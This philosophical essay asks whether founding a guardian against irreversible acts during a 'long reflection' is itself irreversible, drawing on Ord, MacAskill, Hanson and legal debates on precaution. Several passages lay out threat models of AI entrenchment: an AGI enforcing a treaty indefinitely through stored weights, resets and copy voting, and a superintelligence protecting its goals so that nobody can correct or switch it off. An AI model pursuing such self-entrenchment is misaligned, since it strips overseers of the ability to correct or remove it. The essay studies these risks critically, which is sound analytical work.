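# Is creating a guardian against irreversible acts itself an irreversible act?

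## What is a reflection guardian, and why would anyone want one?

A reflection guardian is a hypothetical authority, human or artificial, with the power to block acts that nobody could undo. It would protect a *long reflection*, a proposed period of centuries or more in which humanity works out what is of value before acting irreversibly. A long reflection might need a guardian if people do not refrain from such acts voluntarily. The long reflection is an idea from moral philosophy, developed mainly by the philosophers Toby Ord, at Oxford, and William MacAskill, at the research organisation Forethought.

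An authority strong enough for this job could also be very hard to remove, so creating it and giving it its power (the *founding act*) might be one of the least reversible things humanity ever did.

### The long reflection

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) proposes that humanity first reach existential security, then undertake the long reflection, and only then set about achieving its potential. The forum essay *What is existential security?* reproduces the main passages on this strategy.

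An existential risk, in Ord's usage, is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out. Existential security is a condition in which that risk is low and stays low. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would have an average of only 100 centuries before such a catastrophe. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the risks would add up to 10%, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be slightly above 90%. Ord therefore wants lasting safeguards as well as success against current dangers, so the first phase already involves building institutions meant to outlive their builders.

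MacAskill described the second phase in two interviews from 2018, and *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) excerpts both at length. He imagines perhaps ten billion people debating what is of value for 10,000 years. They have cut the risk of extinction to almost nothing, they understand the world far better than anyone does now, and they hold off from settling other stars or steering civilisation in one particular direction. He favours waiting because even brilliant, morally serious people can be badly wrong. Aristotle thought slavery was justified, and MacAskill thinks people today probably make mistakes of the same size. A civilisation that spread across the galaxy guided by its current opinions would take those mistakes with it.

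He also warns that telling a very capable AI to find out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do", even though he has some sympathy for the view that moral questions have true answers. AI systems could supply arguments, and people would make the judgments, at least to begin with.

Proposed lengths for the period vary widely. *Long reflection*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill. These figures seem less strange given that the last stars may burn for another hundred trillion years, a hundred million times as long as MacAskill's figure.

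More recently, MacAskill (2026) loosened the idea in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* He treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", his word for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. He adds that the reflection might not take long, because superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in every field) could do a great deal of thinking quickly. That would shorten a guardian's term, but it would not obviously reduce how strong the guardian needed to be during it.

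### Irreversible acts and lock-in

An *irreversible act* is one that cannot be undone, or that would take more resources to undo than anyone is likely to be able or willing to use. Rather few acts are physically impossible to undo, but many more are irreversible because people lack the resources or the will to undo them.

The standard example is the self-replicating space probe, a small craft that can build industry and more probes from whatever it finds on arrival. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send such probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. Nothing launched later could overtake them, and because the universe is expanding, some destinations eventually pass out of Earth's reach. If star systems also prove much easier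 to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first can keep them for good.

A second case is a superintelligent AI that protects its own goals and power against interference. Once it is more capable than everyone who might wish to change it, nobody can correct it or reverse the decision to switch it on. Someone might even make that decision deliberately, for instance to have an incorruptible peacekeeper between distant settlements.

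The third example involves no physical barrier. *Persistent Path-Dependence* discusses people who could edit their own minds, and describes a hypothetical zealot who chooses to become so certain of a religion that no later evidence could change their mind. The technology that made the change might easily reverse it, but the zealot will never ask for that.

*Lock-in* is a related notion, defined here as in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023). An important feature of the long-run future, such as which values guide the powerful, is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and afterwards a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability. These are the probabilities an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours run their course. Human extinction is a lock-in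 event on this definition. So is the departure of many independent groups to colonise space in different directions, if it makes global coordination permanently impossible.

Ord had defined lock-in differently, as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this definition because it depends on who would be making the change. If a ruler could step down tomorrow but certainly never will, change is still possible for the ruler, even though uncertainty about the future has narrowed. Similarly, a guardian might keep a valid legal procedure for its own abolition that nobody will ever use. Their own definition, as they admit, does not separate a rash decision to freeze society from the settled view of people who have thought for centuries and remain willing to think again. It also has no sharp threshold, since "notable"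 uncertainty is a matter of degree.

Irreversible acts and lock-in overlap but are not the same. Burning the only copy of a poem is irreversible but barely changes the long-run future. Conversely, a society could grow steadily surer of its values over several hundred years and become locked in without any single act causing it.

### Why voluntary restraint may fail

If most people agreed that a long reflection was worth having, they could promise one another to wait, but the plan would fail if a single actor broke the promise. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his book, Ord similarly said that if one country holds off on a dangerous technology, others may run ahead and produce much the same risk, a tragedy of the commons between states.

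The chance that nobody launches a fleet of probes falls quickly over time. To use invented numbers, if each of 190 states independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching per year, the chance that none launched for *t* years would be 0.9999 raised to the power 190*t*. That is about 15% over a century and about 6 in a billion over a thousand years. Having fewer capable actors would help for a while. With only five, the chance of getting through a thousand years is about 61%, but over 10,000 years it falls below 1%. Real states would not act independently, and the dependence could easily make things worse, because a state that suspects its rival of preparing a launch has a reason to go first.

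The temptation to break ranks would also be considerable. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, a companion essay in Forethought's series, the solar system's resources could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on Earth. A country or company that took them could outgrow all its rivals without fighting anyone. Some groups would have other motives. A movement certain of its doctrine would see nothing to gain from centuries of debate, and another might join in good faith but leave once the debate turned against it.

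Societies deal with offenders mostly by punishing them afterwards, and with bad rules by changing them once the damage is noticed. Both methods require a chance to respond after the harm is done. As Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview, existential catastrophes don't allow us to learn from our mistakes, because there is no next time. Not every irreversible act is a catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to a probe already travelling at nearly the speed of light. Protection against such acts has to come beforehand, from someone in a position to provide it.

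One response is to want very few powerful actors in the world, perhaps only one, until the danger has passed. In a discussion with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill called this "not an insane view" if any one of many actors could cause a disaster, but he rejects it. He argues that any single actor probably has the wrong moral outlook, even after reflecting. He adds that people who reach total power tend to be worse than average, and that once they have it, they no longer have equals whose disagreement might improve their thinking.

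A reflection guardian is meant to prevent irreversible acts without giving anyone control over the future. It can veto a launch, for example, but cannot choose where humanity should go instead. It therefore never has to decide what a good future is, which is the question the reflection is supposed to answer, so its moral mistakes should do less harm than a ruler's.

That is a real advantage, but a narrow mandate can still require very wide powers. The guardian has to learn of acts before they happen, which means looking inside laboratories, launch sites and data centres. It has to decide which acts count as irreversible, which honest people will disagree about. And it has to be able to stop the strongest state or company on Earth, or that will be the one that defects. The economist Robin Hanson, in an essay excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, thinks coordination on this scale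 would deserve to be called "world government". The veto also favours some ways of life over others, because people who want to remake their own minds or live among other stars lose much more with each year of waiting than people content with the world as it is.

### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill calls the general difficulty the "lock-in paradox" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He writes that some institutions and ideas have to be locked in to prevent a more complete lock-in of values, in a passage quoted in Hanson's critical review of the book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). MacAskill thinks a world with no safeguards would also drift into lock-in, because cultures compete, and over time the ideologies that produced the greatest military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would suppress the rest.

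Most of what MacAskill would protect is fairly diffuse, such as free speech, political experiment and reasonably free migration between societies. But the safeguards can quickly become intrusive. He suggests that international rules might have to keep any country from becoming too populous, so that one culture doesn't overpower all the others. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, objects that the United States and its close allies may already be strong enough to conquer the world, in which case such a rule might require an immediate stop to immigration. That would block one of the main ways people show which societies they prefer, and MacAskill wanted to learn from those choices.

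The paradox is sharper with a guardian, because what would be locked in is an organisation that can use force. MacAskill defines value lock-in as an event that makes a single value system, or set of systems, persist for an extremely long time. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* gives two examples in its account of his book: a world government is established, or a dominating artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do nearly all the mental work people do) emerges and follows fixed rules. A guardian could come close to the first example if people ran it, or to the second if machines did.

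The long reflection has a similar paradox. To preserve options for the future, humanity might have to take measures that themselves risk locking values in. Debate has to stay open while enforcement has to be strict, and it is hard to find a level of enforcement that satisfies everybody. People who expect too much enforcement have a reason to defect early, while those who expect too little have a reason to disarm their rivals before the reflection begins. *Long reflection* records a further criticism, that bringing existential risk close to zero would itself take large irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds. On this view, humanity would have to make decisions in the first phase that it was meant to consider in the second. MacAskill's newer idea of viatopia still has this tension, because his provisional list of its features includes both keeping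 a wide variety of futures possible and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the structures that do so.

### The Council

Suppose 190 states sign a treaty creating a Council whose only power is to block irreversible acts. It cannot levy taxes, write a criminal code or announce what humanity ought to value. If a company prepares to launch self-replicating probes, the Council's inspectors find out and its forces prevent the launch. The Council also stops any laboratory that is about to switch on an AI nobody could correct. People remain free to argue about anything, including whether the Council should exist.

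The states that sign the treaty perform the founding act before the long reflection has taught them anything. If that act is itself irreversible, it is one of the acts a guardian exists to block. To avoid this problem, the states might try to build the Council in stages, make it revocable, or commit it in advance to dissolve. Such a design *escapes* the problem if no equally irreversible decision remains, and *relocates* it if one must still be made at another time or by someone else.

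## How could setting up a guardian become impossible to undo?

The treaty that creates the Council could include a repeal clause, which would legally allow the 190 states to abolish the Council whenever they liked. But enough people would still have to want the repeal, and someone would have to be able to enforce it if the Council resisted. If either condition failed, founding the Council could become irreversible. Several mechanisms could cause such a failure, and most of them strengthen the others.

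### Sole control of enforcement

The Council has to be able to stop the strongest state on Earth, so it can also defeat any state that tries to shut it down. It would be hard to give it the first ability without the second. A company that wanted to launch probes would start by disabling the inspectors and forces in its way, so the Council would have good reason to treat an attack on itself as preparation for an irreversible act.

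In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's main powers are to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control major features of its territory, including taxation. The Council cannot levy taxes, but it needs something close to the power to protect itself. Bostrom adds that a singleton could be almost invisible in daily life, for instance a superintelligent machine that maintained security and did little else. A guardian could therefore leave people alone nearly all the time and still be impossible to remove.

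In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider what a dominant institution would have to control to make sure nobody could ever overthrow it. They think it would need to stop others from acquiring weapons that could threaten it and from settling space beyond its reach, and perhaps also to limit the spread of some ideas. Most of this is already the Council's job. By blocking probe launches and dangerous machines, the Council also prevents much of what could overthrow it, even if its officers have no ambition beyond their mandate.

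However, as long as the enforcers are people, they can stop enforcing. The Council's soldiers come from the member states, and some would refuse to fire on their own countries. Similarly, MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that even a dictator relies on supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that those supporters can desert or rebel. A mutiny would be a dangerous way to end the Council, but the possibility of one would give the staff some leverage over their superiors.

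### No outside rival

A badly run country faces pressure from its neighbours. They may overtake it economically or invade it, its people may emigrate, and a more successful society may inspire reform at home. Bostrom points out that none of these correctives would work on a bad singleton.

The economist Bryan Caplan applied this reasoning to totalitarian states in a post for Econlib (2005). The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long, and Caplan thinks succession was their weak point. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China changed course after Mao. To keep up with freer rivals, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to foreign influences that weaken their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so Caplan considers any movement towards one the great political danger.

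The Council is not totalitarian, and its member states could still compete in most things. But people would have no second Council with better rules, and no planet without a guardian, to compare it with. If the Council became too cautious and blocked thousands of harmless projects, its critics could only argue from theory about what the world was missing.

History offers little direct evidence on how such a body would develop. *Singleton*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests studying isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan, but notes that there are no good examples of large, recent, isolated democracies. It also reports an informal impression that dictatorships are not very stable. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of Old World agrarian states in which the largest empires had few rivals able to invade them, yet all collapsed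 from within as their populations grew and opportunities for the elite ran out. That cause may not apply to a small agency that has no population to tax, but the model shows that a lack of enemies is not enough to make a state last.

Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that even a harmful world government could preserve itself more easily because it would face no outside threats. But he also expected a first attempt to promise too much and to inspire little loyalty, since nations often unite against outsiders. He thought it would end with many people vowing never to try again. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, he worries more about a government that is good at its job. His example is futarchy, his own proposal, in which people choose goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy told to preserve itself for as long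 as possible might be very good at preventing rivals from arising.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes incompetence will keep the Council temporary. A Council too incompetent to last would probably also miss some launches, and it would collapse at a time nobody had chosen, perhaps with probes waiting on the launch pad.

### Enforcement by AGI

The member states might not trust a force of one another's soldiers. Machines that obeyed the treaty and no government could look like a fair solution, and they would also remove the risk of mutiny. In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AGI to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. The same steps would work for the Council's treaty.

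Engineers first align an AGI with the treaty, so that it understands the text and aims to enforce it. They might then put the AGI in command of the Council's forces, or they might build every military and police machine to obey the treaty, refer disputes to the AGI and watch for anyone building machines that would not obey it. They store copies of the AGI's neural weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all. The working machines learn and change over the years, so the institution regularly reloads the original AGI to check that they have kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they had meant.

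Consulting the original helps because written rules always leave gaps. Finnveden and his co-authors observe in *AGI and Lock-in* that nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. But an AGI could spend a long time discussing borderline cases with the states that signed the treaty. Suppose that 300 years later a company offers a treatment that makes people permanently content. The Council could start several fresh copies of the original, give each the arguments in a different order and let them discuss the case. If their answers depended on the order, something other than the treaty would be influencing them.

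Keeping the copies accurate is the easy part. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies fails about 0.03% of the time, and among five about 0.001%. More efficient error-correcting codes do better. The errors have to be independent, so the copies need to be far apart.

Values could change even if they were stored perfectly, because an AGI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might alter what it wants. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes resetting systems often to a state the institution has tested, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and putting important decisions to a vote among many copies. An institution that still feared drift could avoid the arguments that cause it or, in the extreme case, halt all progress in philosophy. That would defeat the purpose of a reflection guardian, since the Council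 exists so that people can follow such arguments wherever they lead.

All of this rests on large assumptions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They also assume that someone can solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. They think solving a fairly easy version would be enough, because human-level systems would be sufficient and a dominant institution could ban competitors that are harder to control. Finally, they assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. The Council would have to acquire that dominance first.

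They argue about what is feasible and don't claim that anyone will do it. They regard the points about storage and resisting attack as solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift because they cannot show that they have found every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to stagnate completely could achieve it.

Hanson doubts that such a system would keep its values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can in principle live forever, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but in his words it "consistently rots". He also sees many good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning could not disturb, as some people expect.

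Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, describes how software rots. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware, parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Each further change takes more work, until the owners throw the program away and write a new one. Hanson sees similar ageing in legal systems and empires, and suggests that global governance might decay too.

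The stored original answers part of this objection because nobody modifies it. But it would have to judge a world that grew less familiar every century, relying on briefings from systems that had changed. This kind of rot also makes a system harder to alter long before it fails, so an ageing Council might become more rigid at first. Old software disappears because its owner is free to replace it, but nobody would have that freedom if the Council's machines treated any replacement as a threat to the treaty.

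In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe treaties that AGI systems could enforce indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret them. Normally, a treaty can end once all its parties regret it, since none of them would insist on keeping it.

### Short terms of power that win longer ones

A guardian that starts out temporary could become permanent. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will last another 20, then use those 20 to secure a further 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, after the speed a rocket needs to leave a planet for good. On this view, the point of no return may come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

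The Council could follow this path without anyone plotting it. In its first decade it might win the right to inspect every large data centre, a sensible request. It would then know more about advanced AI than any of its member states, and could use that knowledge to replace its inspectors with machines. Over the next 40 years it might persuade them to disband forces that no longer seemed necessary. At each stage its officers could honestly say that losing control now would be reckless.

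*AGI and Lock-in* argues that gradual entrenchment is easier than doing everything at once because nobody has to bear the whole burden at the outset, the technology can improve along the way, and people can put off deciding exactly what to make permanent. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill proposes short, extendable periods of reflection, which he hopes will use the same dynamic for good.

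A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the Council's lifespan depends on whether its risk of removal falls over time. Suppose first that the Council has a 10% chance of losing power in every decade. Its chance of surviving 1,000 years (100 decades) is then 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, and on average it lasts about a century.

Now suppose that the Council has a 50% chance of losing power in its first term, 25% in the second, 12.5% in the third, and so on. The chance that nobody ever removes it is

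(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × (1 − 1/16) × …

which comes to about 29%. The table combines both cases with MacAskill's doubling terms of 10, 20 and 40 years, and adds a case in between, in which the risk stays at 10% per term however long the term is.

| Terms completed | Years since founding | Still in power: 10% risk per decade | Still in power: 10% risk per term | Still in power: 50% risk at first, halving each term |
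|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 70 | 48% | 73% | 33% |
| 4 | 150 | 21% | 66% | 31% |
| 5 | 310 | 4% | 59% | 30% |
| 7 | 1,270 | 0.00015% | 48% | 29% |
| 17 | about 1.3 million | practically zero | 17% | 29% |

For the first 70 years, the guardian that may last forever looks weaker than the one with a fixed risk of removal each term, so its early record could badly mislead anyone judging whether it was safe. Nearly all the chances to remove it also come early. If it survives three terms, its chance of lasting forever rises from 29% to 88%. The guardian with a fixed risk is eventually removed, but because each term is twice as long as the last, it still has about a one in six chance of lasting more than a million years.

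A guardian has some chance of lasting forever only if its risks of ending in each future term add up to a finite number. Ord's existential security relies on the same arithmetic, and a Council that kept making itself safer would be protected from its critics in the same way.

Bienen and van de Walle (1989), in *Time and Power in Africa*, report that the longer an African leader had ruled, the lower the risk of losing power. Time already served was the best predictor of whether a leader would stay in power. Part of this pattern could arise because weak rulers fall early and strong ones remain, although differences between leaders and countries had little effect on the result.

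States may age differently from rulers. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), a survival analysis of hundreds of premodern states, found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. According to research reviewed in *The mortality of companies*, firms' lifespans roughly follow an exponential distribution, which means that their risk of death is roughly the same at any age.

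The evidence on states is probably the most relevant to a Council with human staff, and it gives reason to doubt that such a Council would become permanent. It is much weaker evidence about a Council run by AGI, because premodern states had to replace every official within a few decades and their rulers could not consult a perfect copy of the founder.

### A public that comes to prefer the guarded world

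All the mechanisms so far apply to cases where someone wants the Council gone. In a 2021 essay on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that a long reflection might stop people from wanting that.

He starts from the premise that irreversible change is common. People make many small choices that point in the same direction, and within a few decades these add up to changes that would be extremely expensive to reverse. Cities, for example, were rebuilt around the car without anyone deciding it in a single act. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, which are exceptional and fairly local events. This is why he uses the label "world government".

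Such a government would transform society by preventing it from changing. Generations would grow up in a static world devoted to discussing values, and many people would come to see that world as proper and even ideal. They would then decide when the reflection should end. If ending it took a strong consensus, any small group that liked things as they were could block it, and the regime could continue forever. Hanson accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to allow more thought about especially important decisions, but he rejects trying to stop practically irreversible change in all areas.

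Ord wants something milder than the regime Hanson describes. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Ord guesses that the bare minimum of binding international constraints would protect humanity better than a politically uniform world state. The Council is meant to be similarly limited, with a veto over probe launches and uncorrectable AIs but no say over cars. That weakens Hanson's first step, but the limits of the veto are still hard to set. Ord's own examples of potentially irreversible action include genetic improvements to human biology. Humanity can easily change course after one couple edits their child's genes, but probably not after 100 million couples do so over 50 years. The Council must either let this happen or start refusing individual parents, and if it refuses them, it begins to look like the government Hanson had in mind.

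His argument about the exit rule applies even to a very modest Council. The founders would have good reason to require broad agreement before anyone could abolish it, because abolition would permit every act it had been blocking. Under a simple majority rule, 51% of voters could allow a launch that the other 49% could never reverse. But a stricter rule would let a small minority block repeal. If repeal needed all 190 states, and each independently had a 95% chance of voting for it, the motion would pass about once in 17,000 attempts. A 90% threshold would be easier to reach, but 20 states could still block repeal indefinitely.

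A public content with its guardian may not have made a mistake. People might think for 500 years, understand the alternatives well and sensibly decide to keep the Council. Hanson worries that habit would produce the same vote, and that the voters would struggle to tell whether they were choosing from habit or judgment. Felix Stocker, whom he quotes, asks why a humanity able to pursue philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

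Technology could make the contentment much more reliable. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects most new minds after AGI to be artificial, with preferences that their makers can choose. Parents may eventually be able to do something similar for their children. He thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship would probably endorse it sincerely because they had been designed to, so their rulers would have little need for surveillance. The Council would not have to order such design. If the member states preferred patient, risk-averse citizens, each generation would contain fewer people who might vote for repeal, and the Council could leave the repeal clause in the treaty without ever facing a serious attempt to use it.

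## Would the guardian's own rule have forbidden its creation?

If a second group of states asked to create another body with the Council's powers, the Council's inspectors would see from the draft treaty that the new body could become as hard to remove as the Council itself. They would very probably class its creation as an irreversible act and block it. The 190 states that founded the Council also created such a body, but there were no inspectors then to stop them.

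### The argument

This suggests an argument against founding any guardian:

1. Founding the Council is an irreversible act, or at least one that may well turn out to be irreversible.
2. The states found it before the long reflection, so they act without the knowledge they expect the reflection to produce.
3. The reason for blocking irreversible acts is that nobody should perform them until reflection has shown them to be acceptable. This reason covers every irreversible act, whoever performs it.
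4. Therefore the same reason counts against founding the Council.

The mechanisms in the previous section support premise 1. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) thinks it is utopian to expect the great powers to agree on such a durable institution while climate change puts them under growing stress. If he is right, they will never sign the treaty that would create the guardian. But a single dominant power could impose a guardian without a treaty, and that would be no easier to undo.

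Premise 2 follows from the guardian's purpose, which is to protect a reflection that has not yet happened. On premise 3, the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, excerpted by MichaelA, suggests that a long reflection might be warranted before any "irreversible decision of immense importance", such as spreading to the stars. That reasoning isn't specific to space travel, and a permanent world authority seems to fit the description just as well.

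The argument does not show that a guardian is logically impossible. A village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves cannot exist, because he would have to both shave himself and not shave himself, but the Council involves no such contradiction. A country can adopt a working constitution without a referendum even if that constitution requires one for every later change. Critics can still complain that the founders exempted themselves from a test they imposed on everyone else, and the Council's founders face the same complaint. They owe the world the kind of justification they are about to demand from others, and they do not have it yet.

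A contradiction does arise if the founders state their principle too strongly. "Do not perform irreversible acts" forbids founding the Council, but the states can obey it by doing nothing. If the principle is instead "Make sure that nobody performs an irreversible act", and only a guardian could ensure this, the states would break it whether or not they founded one. "Keep irreversible losses as small as possible" avoids the contradiction because it can allow one irreversible act that prevents several worse ones. Ord considers a principle of this last type in *The Precipice*, suggesting that humanity might aim to minimise lock-in.

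### The precautionary principle

Lawyers have had a similar dispute about the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. Weak versions mean only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts these but objects to strong versions, which require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

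His objection is that regulation creates risks too. If a country bans nuclear power, it may burn more coal. Slow drug approval protects patients from bad medicines but also keeps good ones from them. A strict and expensive limit on arsenic in tap water might lead people to dig private wells that contain even more arsenic. In each case the strong principle forbids regulating, doing nothing and everything in between. Sunstein (2008) writes in *Precautions & nature* that the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires".

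Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. For example, they feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they neglect the side effects of regulation. A founder could easily do the same by listing every launch the Council would prevent as a danger but omitting the Council itself.

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), the law professor Noah Sachs replies that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that hardly anyone holds. Sachs defines the strong principle as a burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity that poses a serious threat. Regulators should presume that the activity needs regulating, and its proponent has to overcome that presumption. The proponent need not prove that the risk is zero, because the legislature decides how much risk is acceptable.

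American states license doctors in this way. Requiring a licence reduces the supply of doctors, and when Sachs wrote, about 65 million Americans lived in areas short of health professionals. Despite risks on both sides, all fifty states chose to forbid unlicensed practice. Lawmakers can also plan for known side effects. The Stockholm Convention bans the pesticide DDT worldwide but lets countries register to keep using it against mosquitoes, because a complete ban could increase deaths from malaria.

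Sachs's version suits the Council better than an outright ban would. The Council blocks a probe launch until those who want it show that it meets an agreed standard. By the same reasoning, the states that want a Council must show that founding it is acceptable. On this reading, the objection is that they have not met their burden of proof, though they might still be able to.

The outcome may depend on who carries the burden of proof. Sachs blames the weakness of American chemical regulation on a law that made the Environmental Protection Agency prove a chemical unreasonably risky before restricting it. The agency had to compare the costs and benefits of so many alternatives that it could not get even asbestos off the market. Nobody has ever observed a guardian, so critics would probably fail too if they had to prove the Council dangerous, and the founders would find it just as hard to prove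 it safe.

The parallel is weaker when it comes to who judges the proof. A doctor applies to a licensing board created by a legislature, and the legislature can change the law next year if it turns out badly. The founders of the first guardian set the standard, apply for approval and decide whether to grant it themselves, and they may not be able to correct a mistake. Schliesser complains that MacAskill and his movement have claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. A treaty among 190 states would have a much better claim to consent than a group of philosophers, but most of the people who would live under it have not been born and cannot consent.

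Sachs also admits that his principle does not suit every danger. Nobody proposes an earthquake or an epidemic, so regulators have nobody to ask for proof. Nobody proposes the slow drift towards lock-in that MacAskill expects from competition between cultures either, so a Council that waited for applications would miss it.

### A threshold instead of a ban

Ord does not ask humanity to avoid every irreversible act until the reflection is over. In a passage reproduced on Overcoming Bias, he writes that people need to be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of what they are aiming at before each bold and potentially irreversible action. He has in mind actions that could plausibly lock in substantial parts of humanity's future. This is a threshold, and it can give a different answer from a ban:

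- Under a ban, an act is permissible only if people can undo it.
- Under a threshold, an act is permissible if people can undo it, or if their confidence that it is not a serious mistake is at least *c*.

Suppose the threshold *c* is 99%. A ban on irreversible acts would stop a campaign to wipe out the malaria parasite, but the campaign would pass the threshold if people who had studied the question were 99.9% confident that it was not a serious mistake. If they were only 70% confident that launching self-replicating probes was not a serious mistake, both the ban and the threshold would rule out the launch.

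Before creating the Council, the founders need to be confident that waiting is right and that the Council will protect the wait without doing much else. To use invented numbers, if they are 98% confident in the first claim and 90% confident in the second given the first, their overall confidence is about 88%, well short of 99%. They could plausibly be very confident that waiting is right, because people who disagree about almost everything can still agree to think before they act. Ord asks only for confidence in the broad shape of the goal, so the founders would not have to settle every question in moral philosophy first. They have much less reason to be confident about how the Council will behave, since there are no earlier guardians to learn from and a few decades of good behavior would be weak evidence.

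Small risks also add up when a threshold applies to each act separately. If the world permits 100 irreversible acts, and each has an independent 1% chance of being a serious mistake, the chance that none is a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 0.1% each, it is about 90%. In his notes to *The Precipice*, Ord mentions the alternative of keeping total existential risk within a strict budget for all future centuries. Under such a budget, founding the Council would use part of it before the reflection had begun. If humanity could accept a 10% total risk of a permanent mistake and the founding act carried 8%, all later irreversible decisions would have to share the remaining 2% or so.

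Replacing the ban with a threshold weakens premise 3, because the founders may then act, but only once they are confident enough. How much risk they should accept also depends on the risk of having no guardian, which the next section covers.

### Big decisions before the reflection

The criticism of Ord's first phase, existential security, also applies to the guardian's founders. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker (2020) asks whether humanity can eliminate existential risks "without taking any momentous and irreversible decisions". In the excerpts on Overcoming Bias, he argues that doing so would require radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or a single dominant power, as well as authoritarian institutions able to stop people from acting in their own rational self-interest. His objection applies even if nobody founds anything called a guardian.

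*Long reflection* summarises critics who argue that reducing existential risk and keeping options open conflict so often that it may make no sense to treat them as successive stages.

Ord partly answers this by accepting that some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until existential security has arrived. He wants people to explore those while they work toward it. The 190 states could spend 20 years studying guardianship before they signed anything, and might become fairly confident about that one question while most of moral philosophy remained unsettled. The word "any" also matters in Stocker's objection, which is very strong against someone who wants no irreversible decisions at all before the reflection, but much weaker against someone who would accept only well-supported ones.

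Even so, 20 years is short compared with the centuries that Ord allows for other decisions of this size. A defender could add that a civilisation safe enough to begin a long reflection would already have found a way to control dangerous acts, so it would already be in place when the reflection began. That may well be true, but the defender would then largely concede Stocker's point, because people would have decided before the reflection who holds power over everyone else.

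### The rule starts with the guardian

The founders could answer that the Council's rule binds nobody until the treaty comes into force. This is legally correct, and it also shows that the Council involves no contradiction. But the states wrote the rule because they already thought it wrong to act irreversibly before reflecting. They would be appalled if a company launched a fleet of probes the night before the signing ceremony, even though the launch would be legal.

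That company could use the same defense, as could a laboratory that rushed to switch on an uncorrectable AI before the treaty took effect. If acting before the treaty is an excuse, everyone has a reason to hurry. The states would do better to admit that the reasons for their rule applied all along and to argue that creating the guardian satisfies them.

### An exception that keeps options open

A better reply is that irreversible acts are bad mainly because they close off options, and founding a guardian keeps far more options open than it closes. Ord argues similarly in his notes that some options, such as humanity deliberately causing its own extinction, would destroy nearly all the others, so there is value in closing them off. He calls the principle of locking in only the minimisation of lock-in elegant and reasonable, but thinks people could probably improve on it by delaying the dangerous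 choices or requiring a large supermajority for them. He also suggests that the commitment against existential risk, like a constitution, could be very difficult to overturn without being strictly permanent.

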